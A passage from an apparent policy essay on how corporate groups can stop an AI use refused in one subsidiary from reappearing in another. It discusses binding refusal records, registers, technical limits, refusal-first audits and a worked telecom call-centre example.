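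A ban on owning or running the software would not have covered any of these searches, because another agency ran it and sent back only the results. Austin's ban also covered "information obtained" from face recognition, with some exceptions, but officers still asked for searches. Clearview AI, which supplied Leander's software, forbids police to share their accounts, but that rule didn't prevent the searches because a Leander officer ran them himself and emailed most of the results. A rule on results from other agencies is necessary, but someone also has to check emails and case files for them.

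A New York case is closer to a corporate group, because the police and fire departments belong to the same city government. A fire marshal used Clearview to identify a protester, Zuhdi Ahmed, for the police, whose own policy restricted such searches. A judge later threw out the case against Ahmed and found that the police had relied on the fire department to do "what the NYPD could not", according to the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records* (2025). The society also describes a case in which the police's face recognition section reported no match, and a detective uploaded a match from another police unit hours later. Legal Aid represented Ahmed and has asked the city to investigate the police, so it isn't a neutral source.

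The insurer's headquarters should therefore ban the use of fraud flags to decide claims, whoever produces them, and not just forbid the Frankfurt team to run the model. Headquarters can also tell the sister company to stop sending the flags, whereas Austin's city council can't give orders to Leander.

### Review that follows the use

Many groups assign reviewers by unit, so the German company's reviewers see only German projects. A group can instead have the same people judge a particular kind of use, whichever unit proposes it. In the payoff model, this removes the gain from moving a project to another unit.

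Such a review might have helped at Uber, but it depends on units submitting their projects, and nobody submitted the India test in time.

It also requires reviewers who understand both the technology and the countries involved, and there may be few of them. Units still write the descriptions that reviewers read. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with officials at six German agencies. Some reported "self-censorship" and said they had cut projects down before involving the units that check them. Those cuts may make a project safer, but they may also just make it look too small to worry about.

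### Recording refusals and making them binding

A reviewer in Warsaw can take account of a refusal in Madrid only if they know about it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) requires an EU government that refuses an arms export license to tell the others and explain why. If another government wants to approve an "essentially identical" transaction within three years, it must first consult the one that refused. It may still approve the export, but it must then explain its reasoning in detail.

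Two features of this system would suit a company. First, a negative answer to a formal initial inquiry can count as a refusal. This matters because a team may drop a proposal as soon as it expects to be refused. Second, governments can amend or revoke a refusal, using a form in the Council of the European Union's 2009 guide. Since 2016 they have had a central online database of refusals and consultations.

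EU member states keep the final decision, but a company's headquarters can make a refusal binding on every subsidiary it controls. Reviewers may then become reluctant to refuse anything if a mistake would affect 50 countries, so a binding refusal needs an expiry date and a way to appeal it.

American regulators considered a weaker rule for medical research and dropped it. Ethics boards must approve many studies on people, and government inspectors had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board went to another without disclosing the first review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) reports that most of the 55 comments described little or no first-hand knowledge of this practice, known as board shopping, and many raised concerns about extra work.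 The FDA concluded that board shopping either did not happen or was too small a problem to justify a rule.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a board can't report an earlier refusal it never heard about. The concern about workload is more persuasive for many separate boards than for one company with a shared database.

None of the company cases in the tables clearly began with an internal refusal, so making refusals binding might not have stopped any of them. The argument for binding refusals is mostly theoretical and rests on the payoff model, in which a unit gains by asking again elsewhere after a refusal. Refusals are probably few, so recording them should also take little work.

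### Registers and technical limits

A complete AI register would have helped with the India test but made no difference at Uber or ByteDance.

A lawyer quoted in an article on Mondaq advises companies to start by listing where they use AI and which decisions it affects. The article says compiling this register can be surprisingly hard because employees adopt tools informally and vendors embed them in existing systems. Some employees also hide their use of AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global survey of 48,000 people in which 44 percent admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it.

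Register entries also go out of date. The officials in the German study generally didn't see oversight as continuing after approval. A register is more reliable if someone regularly compares it with invoices and system logs.

Technical limits are the only control on this list that could have stopped the India test before anyone knew about it. A digital key held by the reviewers works even if a team doesn't report itself. Region and account limits work similarly for cloud services, and a company-wide setting that keeps new features off would have dealt with the Copilot default.

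Technical limits mainly burden legitimate work, since even a harmless experiment has to wait for an access key. They also do little about borrowed outputs, which can arrive by email. One Australian manager pointed out that employees can photograph a screen with their phones. Other managers said that administrators with special permissions had installed AI tools without approval, so a company has to supervise the people who can switch the limits off.

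### Managers, pay and employees who speak up

A risk officer who depends on the local boss for promotion is poorly placed to report that boss. Wells Fargo's retail arm had this problem. Having risk officers report directly to headquarters might have helped there and at JPMorgan's trading unit, and might have helped Microsoft get better answers from Israel. It would not have helped with moves that headquarters had ordered.

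Direct oversight costs salaries and travel, but it may pay for itself. *When the Boss Comes to Town* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2020), the study of shorter flights, covered facilities in many industries. According to an article in Strategic Finance, the average company stood to gain 7.9 percent in net profit, but visits can also increase the pressure to cut corners. Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, was known for surprise visits and for firing the lowest-performing tenth of staff, and local managers felt that his policies put too much weight on short-term results. A visit from headquarters may make things worse if the visitor asks only about sales.

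Pay rules can make managers less interested in a move, though they don't detect one. A company could hold back part of a bonus for several years and withhold it permanently if a use causes harm. Giving managers no credit for revenue from a use that skipped its review would be simpler, because nobody would have to estimate the harm. That rule might have discouraged an early launch in Bing.

Some evidence suggests that performance targets can support careful work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI or check it for problems such as bias and poor privacy. Some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which kept employees doing this laborious work. But a manager who loses money for every reported incident has a reason to report fewer.

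Employees who spoke up or leaked documents exposed more of the Microsoft and OpenAI problems than any formal control did. Protecting such employees costs little, and it can work even when headquarters is at fault, if reports go to the directors or a regulator. Two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend reporting outside the organization when internal channels fail.

Employees' reports tend to come late, though, and employees can report a skipped review only if they know that one was due. Secrecy laws may also prevent them from reporting, as Microsoft's concern about security clearances suggests. When a move is lawful and public, as Uber's was, employees have nothing to reveal.

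### Audits that start with refusals

Auditors usually look at projects the company has approved, but to find a use that has moved, they should begin with the ones it refused. For each refusal in the past three years, they can search the register, cloud logs and supplier invoices for a later project with the same purpose, data and effect on people. They should also check whether the same staff or budget was involved.

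It is usually better to check every refusal than to take a sample. Suppose a group has refused 40 uses, and four have reappeared somewhere. If the auditors pick ten refusals at random, the chance that their sample contains none of the four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

They therefore have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one renamed use, even if they recognize every one they check. If they check all 40 but recognize each renamed use only half the time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, assuming the misses are independent.

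An audit like this could have found the New York detective's second match, but it would not have found the India test, which nobody had refused. It would mainly require auditors' time, much of which will go to projects that merely resemble a refused one. The audit will also miss any use in an account the auditors can't see.

### Central or local review

In a centralized arrangement, one team reviews every significant AI use in the company, while in a federated one, headquarters sets common rules and the units do most of the reviewing. The federated arrangement appears to be the most common, according to the analyst firm Verdantix's *Strategic Focus*, which relies partly on conversations with AI leaders. A playbook described in the World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* (2026) advises companies to start with central oversight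 and give units more responsibility as they become more capable.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look inside a large group. Researchers from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. Its charter of AI principles formally applied to every unit, but in 2024 headquarters was still working out how to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Often there was no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group.

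Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that headquarters set minimum standards and supply tools while the units carry out their own reviews. They advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control". Visibility would help with moves headquarters doesn't know about, but it isn't enough if a unit can ignore the advice. Headquarters had helped develop more than half of the AI systems in use in this group, so it could have attached conditions to them.

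The study relied on interviews and documents, without access to code or system data. The proposed framework has no test results yet. Some of the researchers also worked on the company side of the project.

Deng and colleagues found clear progress across the industry since about 2023, with more specialist jobs, oversight boards and mandatory checklists. But in more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed, companies gave this work lower priority than developing AI. Review teams were often badly understaffed, and employees feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, but they have little obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

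There is no good evidence yet that either arrangement prevents more harm than the other. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. Just nine included participants from Asia, so the studies provide little evidence about the distant offices where supervision may be weakest.

Medical ethics boards are much older but have the same problem. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that federal regulators had not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because the regulators lacked validated measures. A large organization could learn more about how well AI review works by introducing central review in some units a year before others, then comparing the two sets of units on incidents, delays and uses that reappeared after being refused.

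### What stricter review can get wrong

Central reviewers can be slow and may know little about where people will use a system. Managers in the Australian study said that planning and regulatory cycles of four or five years made it hard to adopt new technology in time, and employees used their own tools instead. A Sydney lawyer quoted by Mondaq thinks central AI committees are not sustainable as AI use spreads, and wants business units to take over more of the work.

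This is a good argument against sending everything to headquarters, but a weaker one against central review of the few uses that are risky or that someone has already refused. A group can let units approve routine uses themselves. For the rest, it can give the central team a deadline and include a local reviewer who knows the country's labor law and the people affected.

One strict standard can also block work that is lawful and useful elsewhere. Another lawyer in the Mondaq article warns that companies following the strictest law everywhere "won't feel the benefits of lighter regimes". Even so, under international guidance on money laundering, reproduced by Better Regulation, a bank's foreign offices should apply the stricter of the home and local rules. That makes sense here because dirty money that enters through one lax office can reach the whole bank.

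Whether one unit's refusal of an AI system should bind other units depends on the reason for it. If a German subsidiary refuses a system because it has not yet consulted its employees' representatives, that is no reason to ban the system in Singapore. If it refuses because the system wrongly flags one customer in five for fraud, the reason applies in Singapore too, unless someone shows that the system works better there. Units should therefore record why they refuse a system. A refusal based on local law should bind the units where that law applies, and one based on harm should bind the whole group until there is new evidence.

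The objection that heavy review drives AI use out of sight has the most evidence. Only one of the 27 Australian organizations reported no unapproved use, which it attributed to early and thorough blocking. Managers elsewhere warned that a ban would move AI use to personal devices, where one said "we can't see it at all". Detecting Shadow AI cites a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves almost as much risk as the baseline approach. Many of the Australian organizations preferred to offer an approved tool, sometimes before blocking others.

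However, most of this evidence concerns employees who use chatbots for drafting and research. The Australian managers knew of no hidden AI agents. A system that evaluates every employee in a call center is harder to hide because it needs recordings, a supplier and usually a budget. A group can set fairly loose rules for a chatbot that tidies up emails and still be strict about software that affects people's pay.

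### One refused use, from request to audit

Suppose a telecom group based in Paris has call centers in Dublin and Manila, each run by a separate subsidiary. In January the Dublin subsidiary asks to use software that listens to calls and scores how stressed or enthusiastic each employee sounds. Managers would use the scores in performance reviews.

The request names the supplier and describes the data, the people affected, the output and who would use it. It also includes a question about whether anyone has refused or withdrawn a similar proposal. Reviewers from headquarters and a labor lawyer in Dublin consider the request together and refuse it in February for two reasons.

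The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the group must follow this ban wherever the act applies. The reviewers also find that the supplier can't show the scores are accurate for people with different accents, a finding that binds every subsidiary.

Their record describes the refused use as "inferring employees' emotions from their voices in order to evaluate them" and does not rely on the product's name. The record covers scores from outside suppliers and from the group's own software, and it expires after three years. Technical staff switch off similar features in the call software in both countries, and the purchasing department gets a list of suppliers to watch for.

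In September the Manila subsidiary proposes a coaching tool.

| | Dublin, January | Manila, September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the project | Emotion analytics | Conversation coaching |
| Supplier | Company A | Company B |
| Input | Employees' voices | Employees' voices |
| What the software infers | Stress and enthusiasm | "Energy" and "warmth" |
| Effect on the employee | Performance review | Coaching and a monthly bonus |

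A search for the project's name or supplier would not connect Manila's tool to Dublin's earlier proposal. The register shows the match because it also records the input, the inference and the effect on people. Manila's reviewer then can't approve the tool without consulting the people who refused Dublin's version. Nobody needs to accuse Manila's managers of arbitrage, since they may never have heard of the earlier proposal.

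The reviewers have ten working days. They conclude that the AI Act probably doesn't apply if only managers in Manila use the scores, but that it might if the scores also went to Paris. The concern about accuracy still applies, so Manila submits a test on 200 of its own calls. The software's judgment of whether an employee was stressed matched the employee's own account 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reviewers decide that this is too inaccurate to affect anyone's bonus and uphold the refusal. They suggest software that finds abusive language from customers in call transcripts and doesn't score employees. That would be a different use, with its own review.

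Manila's managing director can appeal to the group's risk committee. If the chief executive overrules the refusal, the directors receive the reviewers' reasons and the chief executive's reply together, so headquarters can't quietly exempt itself.

A year later, auditors who report to the directors check supplier invoices and the settings of the call software in both countries and find nothing. They then read the bonus calculations of 50 employees in Manila and notice a column called "tone". An outside contractor that handles overflow calls has been rating the subsidiary's employees with its own software and sending the ratings in a monthly report.

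The refusal covers borrowed scores, so headquarters orders the managers to stop using them and has the contractor delete the ratings. It recalculates the affected bonuses and tells the employees what happened. The auditors also ask when the ratings began. If the contractor had included them for years, Manila's managers may not have realized that the refusal applied. If the ratings began two weeks after the refusal, at the request of the manager who had proposed the coaching tool, that would be good evidence of internal arbitrage.
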